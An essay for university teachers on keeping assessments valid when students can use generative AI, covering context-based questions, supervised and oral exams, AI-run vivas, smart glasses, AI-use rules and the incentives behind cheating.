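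Of these methods, putting material in images has lost the most protection. The Dominican guide recommended images because "ChatGPT only takes text input", and warned in the same passage that this would change. Students can now upload a screenshot about as quickly as they could copy text. Hand-drawn work may still be somewhat difficult for AI. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked handwritten university exams. It characterised full-credit answers accurately on every question except one that asked for a drawing, where it was accurate for five of nine students. This is weak evidence, because it covers only nine drawings from one exam, and judging a student's sketch is a different task from reading a printed figure.

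### Local data, earlier work and physical tasks

Participants at a 2025 conference for computing educators still proposed contextualised tasks for take-home work, along with personalised and visual ones (*ACM COMPUTE 2025 Best Practices Track Proceedings*, 2025). They expected AI to solve such tasks only with several revisions and some human judgement, but they had not tested this.

*Assessment Design in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a database module whose teachers tested draft exam questions on AI. AI often answered generic questions with competent-looking queries and fluent prose that left out the distinctions the module was meant to teach. The most effective revisions used the teachers' own database structures, short professional scenarios, the module's own terminology, and constraints that were easy to overlook. The revised questions were harder to answer with little effort, but AI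 was still useful for answering them.

An AI tool that can open files and run code can analyse data it wasn't trained on, so giving each student a different dataset doesn't provide the intended protection against AI. It still prevents students from copying each other's results, or last year's, which may be reason enough to do it.

A task that builds on a student's own earlier work keeps that work from AI only if the student doesn't upload it. If AI wrote the earlier work, it will already be in the chat history. Ding (2025), in *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems*, nevertheless argues that linked problems, where the output of one stage becomes the input of the next, resist AI better than separate ones. Ding's reasons are that language models have trouble reasoning over many steps and can take in only a limited amount of text.

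Linked stages give an early mistake more chances to spread, but ChatGPT did better in the 2023 textbook test when it saw the parts together, and an agent can now check each stage before starting the next. The teacher's feedback between stages may also help AI. Kästner used to let students resubmit some assignments to regain lost points, and came to believe that some were handing in AI's answer without thinking and then looking only at the problems the graders had found. Students who resubmit now lose 10% of the marks. Earlier work is a safeguard if the student produced it under supervision, because the teacher then knows where it came from.

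Physical tasks have lost less of their resistance to ChatGPT than the other tasks in this section, because a chatbot can't prepare a microscope slide or take part in a debate in person. Ofqual distinguishes live performances, demonstrations and physical artefacts from outputs that AI can generate more easily, such as long written answers, images, audio and code. MIT's committee thinks that learning goals involving laboratory, project or performance work may not need much adjustment.

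Assessing a performance or a physical object gives strong protection against AI use when an examiner watches the performance or handles the object, but much weaker protection when the examiner sees only a file. If the mark depends on a report written at home, AI can invent the readings, as ChatGPT did with its settling times in the Illinois course. The Dominican guide suggested videos and podcasts as a way to avoid text generators altogether, but Ofqual now includes audio and video among the things AI can produce.

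### How well such tasks did in a trial

Researchers at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, tested 59 questions of 17 types between March and July 2024. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* reports that 43 markers graded 944 scripts. AI's answers earned a passing mark on 58 of the 59 questions. AI could pass even the most robust types, which included writing for a particular audience, observation by the learner and reflection on practice at work. These all resemble tasks people do outside university.

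The one failure was on an activity plan, which the team called a role-play question in their FE News summary. It required students to apply specific module material, and the markers had unambiguous guidance on what to look for. This suggests that course context may work only if students earn marks for using it. If a question mentions week 4 but a general answer can earn 14 marks out of 20, at most six marks depend on the week 4 material. Still, this was one question out of 59, and the tools have improved since.

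Kofinas et al. (2025), in *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments*, ran experiments at two British universities on "authentic" assessments, which are tasks modelled on real work. They concluded that universities cannot rely on these alone to control AI's effect on academic integrity. By spring 2026, the Open University was telling staff in its *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) that no assessment is AI-proof and that they should assume students have powerful tools.

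### Questions meant to force "low-probability" predictions

The University of Louisville's *Test Question Design to Disrupt Generative AI Misuse* recommends unusual questions that "force these tools into low-probability prediction territory". The reasoning is that textbook questions are common in a model's training data, so the model is more likely to fail on an invented scenario.

One of the university's examples turns a general question about the ethics of relocating a factory into one about River City Ales, a fictional Louisville brewery. The company wants to move its bottling to southern Indiana to lower transport costs, but must weigh this against union agreements covered in Lecture 4. Students have to say which factor creates the main conflict.

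The argument confuses the probability of the question with the probability of its correct answer. Hardly anyone would have written a question about River City Ales before, but whether AI gets it right depends on P(answer | question), the probability of the correct answer given the question, and the model generates each word using the whole question. This question nearly gives its answer away by naming the union agreements as the thing to balance against lower costs. The only thing that might stop AI here is not having Lecture 4, which a student can supply.

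The university cites no tests of its advice, and the nearest evidence gives it only limited support. In Ul Haq and Cabot's certification study, rewording the questions reduced the models' performance only slightly, although rewording is a smaller change than writing a question about an invented brewery. The database module's trials show that local scenarios can make AI's first attempt worse. That is a reason to try such a scenario and test it, but the trials don't show that unfamiliar wording forces mistakes.

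Unusual questions can also be bad ones. Another of Louisville's revisions asks which "data distribution anomaly" would make an independent samples t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, produce a false positive on the class's data. At the usual threshold, the test produces false positives about 5% of the time even when the data have no anomaly, so students who know this may find the question harder than those who don't.

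Teachers should also check where such advice comes from. Boise State University's *Securing Academic Integrity* offers seven kinds of "AI-proof" exam question, but says that ChatGPT 4 supplied the questions and examples, some of them adapted. One question asks students to compare symbolism in nineteenth-century British and twentieth-century American literature, which a chatbot can do without any course material.

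### One question in three versions

To see how much each kind of context adds, suppose students in an ecology course have learned to estimate how densely a plant grows by counting the plants inside a quadrat, a square frame laid on the ground.

1. Generic: "Explain two sources of error in quadrat sampling and how to reduce them."
2. Course-anchored: "Using the class's counts from the two campus meadows and the method from week 4, explain which density estimate is less reliable."
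3. Tied to an observed event: "On Tuesday your group and another group counted the same ten quadrats and got different totals. Describe what the groups did differently, and work out whether it could explain the gap."

A student can paste the first version into any chatbot and submit the reply. Nothing about the answer depends on having taken the course.

To have AI answer the second version, the student also has to upload the spreadsheet of counts and the week 4 slides, or have an agent find them on the course site. AI can then calculate how much the counts vary in each meadow and write the explanation. Tying the question to course material catches students who paste in only the question, and makes last year's answers useless. It also gives honest students real data to think about, which is probably the best reason to do it.

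With the third version, AI has no information about what happened on Tuesday, but a student who was there can supply it in two sentences, by saying that the totals were 84 and 61 and that the other group counted plants that touched the frame. AI will then do the reasoning from what the student noticed: the gap is 2.3 plants per quadrat, so two or three plants on the edge of each frame would account for it.

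A student who stayed at home can get those two sentences from a friend or ask AI to guess, and plants on the edge of the frame are an obvious guess. The teacher can catch a wrong guess only with a record of the day, such as field sheets that each group handed in before leaving. Even then, the third version shows at best that the student was present and paying attention. If the teacher wants to assess whether students can reason about sampling error, students have to do that part in the field while the teacher is there.

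### What context-based questions cost

The third version also takes the longest to mark, because the marker has to compare each answer with what that group did. Three extra minutes per script would add seven and a half hours for a class of 150. The teacher also needs a new question every year, since Tuesday's event won't happen again. MIT's committee expects instructors to spend significant time redesigning their courses or deliberately keeping parts as they are.

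Questions that depend on context can exclude students who have done nothing wrong. The Dominican guide warns that questions with images may be a problem for students with vision impairments, and that anyone who misses a class for medical reasons will need an alternative to a task based on it. An equivalent alternative is hard to write, because a student who was ill on the day of the ecology fieldwork could answer only from other people's accounts, as would a student who skipped it.

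Questions about personal experience make it easy for students to submit invented answers. Both AACOM and Boise State recommend reflection because, in their view, AI struggles to produce it, yet the Dominican guide had already reported AI writing passable "personal" essays for college admission. AI can make up a difficult patient on a clinical placement in a few seconds, and a marker will rarely be able to check. Students may also invent things without AI when a question asks them to disclose more than they want to. Boise State's example asks future healthcare professionals to reflect on their own biases. Honest students with dull answers may then get lower marks than students who made up more interesting ones.

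Students who count on AI may do very badly on a task that resists it. *AI and CS teaching* (Reiter, 2026) describes a course at the University of Aberdeen with an unusual programming assessment that is not straightforward to do with a language model. This year attendance at lectures and labs fell quite a bit and the failure rate "skyrocketed". Reiter suspects that some weak students don't bother with difficult material because they assume AI will get them through. The drop in attendance could have other causes, but a teacher who knows that a task resists AI has good reason to tell students at the start of the course, while they still have time to learn the material.

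Ofqual adds that more specific tasks may in some cases increase the risk of other forms of malpractice. If a good answer depends on what a speaker said in one talk, students who missed it have a reason to ask for a classmate's notes. A narrow task may also have so few good answers that it is hard to tell independent work from copying.

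## Choosing what to supervise: written exams, oral exams and vivas

A question that AI answers well can still be a good test if students have to answer it without AI. Supervision therefore works for ordinary questions as well as unusual ones, and it still works as AI models improve. But supervision takes staff time, rooms and equipment, and some kinds of work don't fit into a supervised session. Teachers have to choose which tasks to leave open to AI and which to supervise closely enough that they have good reason to believe students used only the permitted tools.

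### Securing a task or leaving it open

Suppose a statistics teacher wants to know whether students can choose the right test for a dataset without help, and whether they can turn messy data into a useful report. Choosing the test needs a supervised task, because AI can do it for them. The report could be unsupervised, since working analysts use AI too, but its mark would then show what students can produce with AI and would be misleading as evidence of unaided skill.

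A secure task can include AI. Students could work in a supervised room with one approved chatbot and have their questions to it recorded.

An unsupervised task with a ban on AI is the hardest option to defend. Nobody can check whether students obey the ban, so those who do may get lower marks than those who don't. Still, some students follow rules that nobody can enforce, and the psychologist Guy Curtis objected to an all-or-nothing choice in *The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2025).

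### Deciding across a whole degree

The University of Sydney began developing its "two-lane approach" in 2023 and brought it into its assessment rules in 2025. Lane 1 is for secure assessments, which students complete in person under supervision, with the teacher deciding whether to allow AI. Lane 2 is for open assessments, where teachers can't ban AI and help students use it well.

Sydney chooses which assessments to secure by looking at the whole degree. Staff start with the programme's learning outcomes (what a graduate should know and be able to do) and find points in the degree where a secure assessment can confirm each one. A course may therefore have little or no secure assessment if staff check the same outcome in another course.

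Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), takes a similar view but leaves universities more choice. Its 2023 guidance, *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence*, recommended securing assessment at the points across a programme where the university decides whether a student may progress or graduate, and basing those decisions on several kinds of assessment. Its 2025 follow-up, *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, describes three routes: planning secure assessments across the programme, securing at least one assessment in every course, or combining the two.

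Securing at least one assessment in every course is easier to organise than a programme-wide plan, because each teacher can act alone, but it produces more exams. A degree with 24 courses would need at least 24 secure assessments, while a programme-wide plan might manage with eight. The plan works only if the people who run the courses agree on who checks what, and keep to it when someone redesigns a course. Planning this way is especially hard for degrees that let students choose most of their courses, since two students may have few courses in common.

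Neither approach automatically produces the list of outcomes to secure. A sensible way to draw up the list is to ask what would go wrong if a graduate couldn't achieve each outcome unaided. A nurse has to calculate a dose correctly when no chatbot is at hand, so that outcome needs at least one secure check, and probably more. Timing also matters, because a final-year check on programming comes too late to help students who couldn't program when their second-year courses required it.

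Marks from open tasks can still distort the final result. If secure tasks carry 40% of a degree average and open tasks 60%, a student who scores 45 on the secure tasks and 85 on the open ones finishes with 69, one mark short of a first-class degree in the UK. Requiring a pass on the secure tasks wouldn't change this if the pass mark were 40. The university would have to give the secure tasks more weight, or mark some of the open ones as pass or fail.

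### What England's regulator found and what it can enforce

On 11 November 2026, the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, and Advance HE, a membership organisation for universities, published a study of how institutions are responding to AI. The study put new pressure on English universities to secure their assessments. According to the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026), it drew on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September. Of these participants, 91 were students or student representatives, according to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026).

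The study found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge or skills the assessments are meant to test. It also found that universities usually can't tell for certain whether a student has followed their AI policy, and that students are often unclear about what the policy allows. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that interviewees described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got similar marks to people who had worked unaided.

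Such accounts can't show how common the practice is, because they are second-hand and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to take part. A larger survey, HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026), found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work, but "help" includes permitted uses such as having a concept explained. Tests such as the Open University's provide firmer support for the claim about what AI can do.

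The regulator concluded that secure approaches that keep students from using AI "will often be the most effective". It also favoured tasks that reflect real work and include AI, as long as they still measure what they should. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), who work for the two organisations, wrote a blog post with the same title as the study, *Making AI work for students*. They list exams, presentations, performances and practical assessments as ways to keep AI out, and praise the University of Bath for its own two-lane model, in which every assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free environment or assumes that students will use AI.

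The regulator, the Office for Students, can enforce its conditions of registration, but it can't fine a university simply for setting too few exams. One condition requires that "each assessment is valid and reliable" and that academic regulations are designed to make awards credible. The text of this condition in the *Regulatory framework* dates from 24 November 2022, six days before ChatGPT came out. EconoTimes lists the possible sanctions as extra registration conditions, fines, and suspended access to student support funding or the regulator's own grants.

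The word "each" could matter to a university that wants to copy Sydney, because a secure exam in the third year doesn't make an unsupervised essay in the first year valid. The university needs to justify the essay separately. It could argue that the essay measures how well students write with AI, provided the marking criteria and course description match that claim.

According to the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), the conditions give little detail on how to do any of this, and participants in the study had asked for more clarity. The regulator responded with guidance on effective practice. HEPI's opinion piece *Verifiable judgment* argues that the regulator should go further and make AI assessment policy an auditable condition of registration, so that institutions can't interpret it as they like. Fleming and Harrison-Graves warn that heavy-handed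 intervention could constrain innovation.

### Objections to more exams

The publication drew criticism within a week. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, says that going back to in-person exams is a poor way to test students' skills. This is a strong objection to three-hour exams written from memory. Few jobs require that kind of writing, and a student who can't plan, research and revise a long piece may still do well in the exam.

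Supervised assessment covers much more than closed-book exams. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the regulator's report used the word "traditional" only once, when describing the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments, which includes closed-book exams and other practical options. A student can analyse a new dataset in a supervised computer room, examine a patient or defend a design. But a supervised afternoon can't replace a ten-week project. A university that needs to know whether students can carry out such a project will have to accept weaker evidence or build checks into it.

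Rust also fears that universities will scrap coursework, and with it decades of progress in assessment. Coursework gives students practice and feedback, which remain useful even when its marks are weak evidence of what students can do. Universities could keep the coursework but move most of the marks to secure tasks. Students may then stop doing work that hardly counts, or hand it to AI. Teachers can reduce this risk by basing the secure task closely on the coursework, so that anyone who skipped the practice will probably do badly.

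Cost is harder to answer. QAA, the UK's quality agency for higher education, warns in *The perfect storm* (2026) that the approaches universities are turning to can be among the most resource-intensive, at a time when budgets are tightening. McVitty similarly complains that most education leaders are working without a roadmap or much money, and would benefit more from advice on how to make the changes than from being told what to do. The regulator's side replies that institutions remain responsible for their standards. McVitty accepts this, but it doesn't provide the money for examiners. That shortage is one reason to secure a few important outcomes well instead of adding an exam to every course.

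Universities UK, which represents universities, asked for flexibility because different subjects need different assessment methods, according to 凤凰网's *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The request is reasonable as long as each department can explain how it knows what its students can do.

A secure exam can still measure the wrong thing. Research with students in Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) found that the gap between submitting work and understanding it predates AI, and that assessment design is widening it. For example, a closed-book exam that repeats last year's questions rewards memorised answers, whether or not students understand them.

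### Handwritten exams

A handwritten exam in a hall shows what students can recall and work out alone in a fixed time. It suits proofs, short explanations, diagrams and calculations. It can't show whether students can find sources, run a program or improve a draft, and essays written at speed are a poor guide to how well someone writes with more time.

Written exams disadvantage students who find writing slow or painful, including some with dyslexia, arthritis or an injured hand. The usual adjustments are extra time, rest breaks, a separate room, a computer or someone to write down what the student dictates. Anxious students may underperform when one session decides most of the mark. Two shorter exams, or a chance to resit, reduce the effect of one poor performance without allowing students to use AI.

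Universities are already familiar with most of the work involved in running a written exam. For 120 students in a two-hour exam, four invigilators working two and a half hours each add ten hours of staff time. Marking at 20 minutes per script takes 40 hours, four times as long. Replacing an essay with an exam may therefore save staff time if the scripts are quicker to mark than the essays. Supervision would take more staff time if many students with adjustments needed separate rooms.

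### Exams on locked-down computers

Lockdown software stops students from opening other programs or websites during an exam. Students can type and edit their answers and, with a suitable set-up, run code, use a spreadsheet or consult a fixed set of documents. This makes the exam more like real work than a paper exam is, and the typed answers are legible.

Lockdown software controls only the computer it runs on. It can't detect a phone or a sheet of notes, so an exam taken on a locked laptop at home is not secure, and one in an exam hall still needs an invigilator. University machines are safer than students' own, which vary too much for staff to check. Typing helps many students who struggle with handwriting, but the software can interfere with screen readers, dictation and other assistive programs. Students who rely on these need to try the exact set-up well before the exam.

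Computer rooms, spare machines and technical support make this format more expensive than paper exams. A university with only 60 suitable computers has to examine 120 students in two sittings, and then needs either two versions of the exam or a way to keep the groups apart.

### Remote proctoring

In remote proctoring, students take an exam at home while software records them through a webcam, and a person may watch live or review the recording. The exam can use the same questions as any other computer exam. Distance students don't have to travel, but remote proctoring gives much weaker evidence of who did the work than supervision in person.

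Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested one such product at the University of Twente in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021). Thirty computer science students took an exam, and the researchers had asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked independently caught one. With only six cheats, the software's true detection rate could still be as high as 39% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/6)), and these students had more technical skill than most. Both the products and the tools for cheating have changed since 2021. Most of the students thought proctoring would deter cheating, and the researchers compared proctoring to a placebo.

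Supervising exams by camera also causes problems. Some disabled students move, look away or speak aloud in ways that software may flag, and students who share a small home may have no quiet room. In 2022 a US federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by scanning his bedroom before a test. Universities also have to pay the supplier and find staff to review the flags. For distance students, a local test centre usually gives better evidence. If the class is small, an oral exam by live video may too, because the examiner can at least adapt the questions to the answers.

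### Oral exams

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask a student to explain an answer, apply it to a new case or say what would change if an assumption were false. These follow-up questions are the main advantage over written exams, because a student who has memorised an explanation often can't adapt it. An oral exam doesn't test writing, though, and in 15 minutes it may cover only two or three topics. Examiners can also be influenced by confidence, accent or charm. It helps to ask every student the same opening questions and to have examiners fill in a marking scheme before they discuss the student.

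Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2012) compared oral and written answers in *Oral versus written assessments*. They randomly divided 99 biology students into two groups and asked both the same questions, one group aloud and the other on paper. The oral group scored significantly higher. Another 29 students, who took both kinds of test, also did better orally. The students tended to be more nervous about the oral test, but many thought it more useful.

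The researchers found no sign that any group of students was disadvantaged, but with so few participants they could easily have missed an effect on, say, students who stammer. Deaf students, autistic students and students working in a second language may also find rapid questions difficult for reasons unrelated to the subject. Showing each question in writing, allowing time to think and offering a practice session would help many of them. A few will need another format, which has to test the same outcome under equally secure conditions.

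An oral exam can take less staff time than a written one. If the examiner decides the mark during the conversation, 120 exams of 15 minutes take 30 hours, compared with 50 for the written exam above. A second examiner raises this to 60. Universities often want a second examiner or a recording, because otherwise a student who appeals has little evidence to cite.

### Oral exams conducted by AI

AI can also conduct oral exams. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, published around the start of 2026, Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe a trial at New York University's business school. A voice agent examined 36 students over nine days, first on their own project and then on a case from the course. The conversations averaged 25 minutes. Three language models marked the transcripts separately, then revised their marks after receiving each other's.

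The trial cost about $15 in fees, or 42 cents per student, while one human examiner would have needed 15 hours for the conversations alone. The fees don't include the time spent building and checking the system, which matters a great deal for a class of 36 but much less for one of 600.

In a survey afterwards, 70% of students agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam, and only 13% preferred it. The agent sometimes asked several questions at once, which would make an exam harder for anyone, especially a student with poor working memory. Ipeirotis and Rizakos could correct that in the instructions.

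Agreement between the three models doesn't mean their marks were right, because they would tend to agree more after seeing each other's marks even if all of them had misjudged a student. A better check would be for experienced examiners to mark a sample of the recordings without seeing the AI's marks. An exam with an AI examiner also still needs supervision, because a student taking it alone at home could get help from a second AI. A supervised room with 20 headsets might be cheap and reasonably secure, although nobody appears to have published a large trial of this.

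### A routine viva after coursework

A viva is a conversation about work the student has already submitted. It lets a teacher keep essays and projects while gathering part of the evidence under supervision. The course requires routine vivas, so they avoid the air of accusation around vivas prompted by suspicion, which raise separate questions of fairness.

The examiner might ask why the student chose one method over another, which source was least convincing, or how to change the program so that it handles a new kind of input. Good answers show that the student understands the work, but not who wrote it, because a student can have AI write a report and then study it carefully. That is acceptable for some courses, but not for one that aims to teach students to write reports, since the viva doesn't test whether they can. An honest student who wrote the report six weeks earlier may also do badly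 because they have forgotten the details, so it is best to hold the viva within a few days and let students bring a copy.

Anxious students may find it easier to talk about familiar work than to answer unseen questions, but they still need the adjustments that help in oral exams. The examiner's time is in addition to the time spent marking the coursework. The table shows the examiner's time for a class of 120, excluding breaks and a second examiner.

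| Who has a viva | Students | Minutes each | Examiner hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 120 | 15 | 30 |
| Everyone, briefly | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| A random fifth | 24 | 15 | 6 |

Sampling a fifth of the class saves 24 hours. Everybody still has to prepare, provided the teacher announces the vivas before students start the work and chooses the names only after they submit it. If 12 of the 120 students had AI write their report, the sample would include at least one of them about 94% of the time.

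On average, though, the sample would include only two or three of the 12, and the other nine or ten would keep their marks. The teacher also gets no secure evidence about the 96 students who weren't chosen, so a sampled viva can't show that each graduate has met an essential outcome. Showing that requires checking everyone, and a five-minute viva for all may be better than a longer one for a few.

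A student is more likely to face a viva if several courses pick students at random. A student who submits AI's work in eight courses, each of which independently picks one-fifth of its students, has an 83% chance of facing at least one viva (1 − 0.8^8). How much that deters students depends on what happens to those who can't explain the work they submitted.

Sampling also treats students unequally. If the viva can lower a mark, the 24 students in the sample face a risk that their classmates avoid, and some may lose marks only because they were nervous. It is fairer to leave the mark unchanged after a satisfactory viva and to give anyone who struggles a second conversation or a supervised task on the same material. The selection also has to be random. If a teacher adds a few suspicious cases, the routine viva becomes an investigation that the students haven't been told about.

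### Smart glasses in the exam room

Supervision works only if the invigilator can tell which devices students have, and glasses with cameras and AI features make that harder. The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) reported that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned in June that wearable technology creates problems that traditional invigilation was never meant to handle. Offences involving devices were already the most common kind of student malpractice in England's exams. Also in June, Liu's *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (2026) described the problem across Asia. In July, Dunya News' *AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China* (2026) reported that invigilators in Guangzhou had caught a student trying to cheat with AI smart glasses.

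The New Zealand case became public in September. An invigilator at the University of Auckland saw a student wearing smart glasses in a test, after an announcement had banned smart glasses and watches. Staff took the glasses away and let the student finish, according to 1News' *Uni student caught wearing smart glasses in exam* (2026). The university then held an academic integrity investigation and imposed a penalty it would not disclose, fijivillage's *Uni student penalised after being caught wearing smart glasses in test* (2026) reports.

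The announcement was important because it banned wearing the glasses at all. A university with such a rule doesn't have to prove how a student used them, which may be impossible afterwards.

An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) went much further, calling the case the tip of the iceberg and saying that wearable AI had dealt exams a death blow. The few cases that invigilators caught don't show how many they missed, so the first claim may be true. The second goes too far, because a student in an exam hall still has to hide the device from invigilators, which a student working at home doesn't have to do.

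Some students need their smart glasses to see. 1News reports that Auckland's invigilators would tape over the camera on a prescription pair rather than take the glasses away, but tape doesn't disable the other features. A university could instead tell students weeks ahead to bring an ordinary pair, and help those who can't afford one. Checking everyone's glasses the same way at the door is also less distracting than approaching a student mid-exam, and it avoids singling out people who wear thick frames.

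## Rules, warnings and incentives that discourage AI use

However much a university supervises students, they do a lot of their work alone and decide for themselves whether to use AI. Many have had no rule to follow. Only a quarter of Brown University's course syllabuses mentioned AI in 2023–24, and a third in 2024–25, according to its *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), which drew on almost 3,000 syllabuses. The share has probably risen since. Michael Littman, who co-chaired the committee, says in Brown University's *Q&A* (2026) that it is really difficult to hold students to a standard that nobody has stated.

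### Writing a rule that students can follow

A missing or vague rule is hardest on students who want to obey it. At Princeton, some feared punishment because they didn't know what the university allowed, an English professor recalls in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*. Fortune (2025) interviewed a psychology student who has ChatGPT help outline her essays and wonders whether that is cheating. Many course rules wouldn't tell her. For example:

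> You may use AI responsibly to support your learning, but the work you submit must be your own.

A rule for a single lab report can be much more definite:

> You may use AI to explain the statistical test and to point out spelling and grammar mistakes. You may not use it to plan, write or rephrase the discussion, or to produce or change data. These rules also cover the AI features in Word and Grammarly. At the end, list each tool you used and what you used it for, or write "none". We set these limits because this report assesses how you interpret results.

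The second rule names activities, so students can check whether a particular use is allowed. It also covers everyday software. Brown's committee thinks "no AI" policies need to address such software because some of it now runs AI automatically. The committee also wants teachers to give reasons for their limits. The assignment sheet is the best place for such a rule, but fewer than half of the Brown teachers who answered the committee's questions put theirs there.

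No rule will cover every use of AI. The lab report rule, for example, doesn't cover whether a student may ask AI if the discussion is convincing. For such cases, Brown's committee suggests treating help from AI like help from another person by default. A roommate is allowed to flag confusing passages in a term paper, so AI could do that too. The psychology student's outlines would probably break the default rule, because a professor elsewhere isn't allowed to supply a custom outline. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because AI can comment on every paragraph at any hour and a roommate can't.

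Rules on what AI use is permitted need to be worded separately from rules on how students declare it. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) proposes declaration forms adapted to each task, on which students record how they used AI within the permitted limits. The form for a programming project might have separate sections for design, code, debugging and the written report, because a statement such as "I used AI" gives the marker very little information.

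### The AI Assessment Scale and traffic lights

Writing a new rule for every task takes time, so many universities offer teachers a ready-made set. The simplest is a traffic light system, where red usually means no AI, amber some AI and green free use. The AI Assessment Scale has five levels. Leon Furze, an Australian educator, first described it in a blog post in 2023 and developed it with Mike Perkins and others. It is now available in more than thirty languages. *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited* (Perkins, Roe and Furze, 2024) describes the original version and a revised one.

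| Level | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI at any point | No AI, under supervision |
| 2 | AI for ideas and structure, but none of its text in the submission | AI for planning, in tasks that assess how students develop ideas |
| 3 | AI for editing, with the student's own version attached | AI for drafting too, with students judging what it writes |
| 4 | AI for specified parts, which students cite and evaluate | AI throughout, directed by the student |
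| 5 | AI throughout, with no need to mark its text | New uses of AI that students and teachers design together |

The original scale ran from red to green. Perkins and colleagues dropped the colours because red could suggest that an AI-free task was bad and green that an AI-heavy one was good, though they accept that traffic-light colours may suit younger pupils. They also dropped the level 3 requirement for students to attach a version they had written themselves, since nobody could reliably verify who wrote it.

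Level 2 is the hardest to apply to an ordinary essay, because a student who uses ChatGPT to plan the essay can also have it write the essay. Furze (2025), in *How I use the AI Assessment Scale*, accepts that from level 2 upwards, allowing any use of AI essentially allows all of it. The revised scale therefore recommends changing the task. In its example, film students submit a storyboard worth 25% of the course mark, and the teacher assesses the plan itself. This works only if the mark still depends on what the students know about planning a film. The teacher can check this by first having AI produce a storyboard.

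Furze's later post, *How (not) to use the AIAS* (2025), lists using the scale for security as the first major mistake. He writes that many students will keep to the level they are given, but a sizeable number won't.

There is little direct evidence for the AI Assessment Scale. In *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action*, Furze, Perkins and colleagues (2024) credit a pilot at British University Vietnam with less misconduct and better results. But when a university starts allowing things it used to punish, recorded misconduct can fall even if students behave as before. The evaluators had also designed the scale.

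### Rules that nobody can check

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that traffic lights, scales and declarations share a basic weakness because they are "discursive" changes, which alter only what teachers tell students about a task. A "structural" change alters the task itself, so that success doesn't depend on students following instructions. For example, a teacher could make a structural change by having students write an introduction in a supervised class, instead of just asking them to write it without AI.

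*We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes* (Carrigan, 2026) identifies three doubtful assumptions behind discursive changes: that students will understand the rule, that they will choose to obey it despite the incentives not to, and that someone can tell whether they did. Corbin and colleagues also object that unenforceable rules take time away from redesigning assessments.

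Carrigan thinks this goes too far. If most students want to learn and follow the rules, clear expectations help them do both. Discussing the rules also lets shared norms develop, and clear limits allow more precise misconduct procedures. Carrigan, who used to run a large postgraduate programme, doubts that universities can closely follow the work of hundreds of students without moving it onto digital platforms, which would make it less secure again.

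Both sides can be right, because they care about different results. Suppose a clear rule reduced the number of AI users in a class of 100 from 60 to 30. Thirty more students would benefit from practising writing, but the teacher still wouldn't know which 70 essays were written without AI, so the marks would remain poor evidence of unaided skill. A clear rule may therefore be enough only when an exercise is mainly for practice.

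### When AI use pays

Some students will break even a clear rule if they expect to benefit. Suppose AI use gains a student 10 marks if nobody proves it, and a finding of misconduct is as bad as losing 100 marks. If *p* is the chance of a finding, the average gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 10/110, or 9.1%. For a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

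A misconduct finding requires someone to flag the work and the university to uphold the case. If checks flag 30% of AI uses and the university upholds 20% of those flags, the chance of a finding is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. A student who cared only about marks would still gain 3.4 marks on average by using AI, even though the penalty is ten times the gain.

| Situation | Chance of a finding | Average gain from AI use |
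|---|---|---|
| As above | 6% | +3.4 marks |
| University upholds 40% of flags | 12% | −3.2 marks |
| Penalty of 200 marks | 6% | −2.6 marks |
| AI use gains 60 marks because the student has written nothing | 6% | +50.4 marks |

Doubling the share of flags that are upheld has slightly more effect here than doubling the penalty, but it helps only if the extra findings are correct. If honest students face a 1% chance of a wrongful finding, they lose one mark on average, and the threshold for deterring AI use rises from 9.1% to 10%.

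Making coursework count for less reduces the gain from cheating, but it may reduce the penalty too. If the penalty is a zero on the same piece of work, halving its weight halves both *G* and *L*, so the threshold doesn't change. Reducing the weight changes the threshold only when the penalty doesn't shrink with it, for example when students found to have cheated fail the whole course.

### What the calculation leaves out

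Students don't know the real chance of being found to have cheated, so they act on their own estimate, which may be 1% or 50% depending on what has happened to their friends. Instructors who ignore cheating or deal with it privately probably lower that estimate. Social Science Space (2026) notes that many instructors don't report cases to the administrators who enforce the rules.

Most people also dislike cheating, even when nobody can catch them. *Preferences for truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments in which people could earn money by lying, for example about a die they had rolled in private. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and larger payments made little difference.

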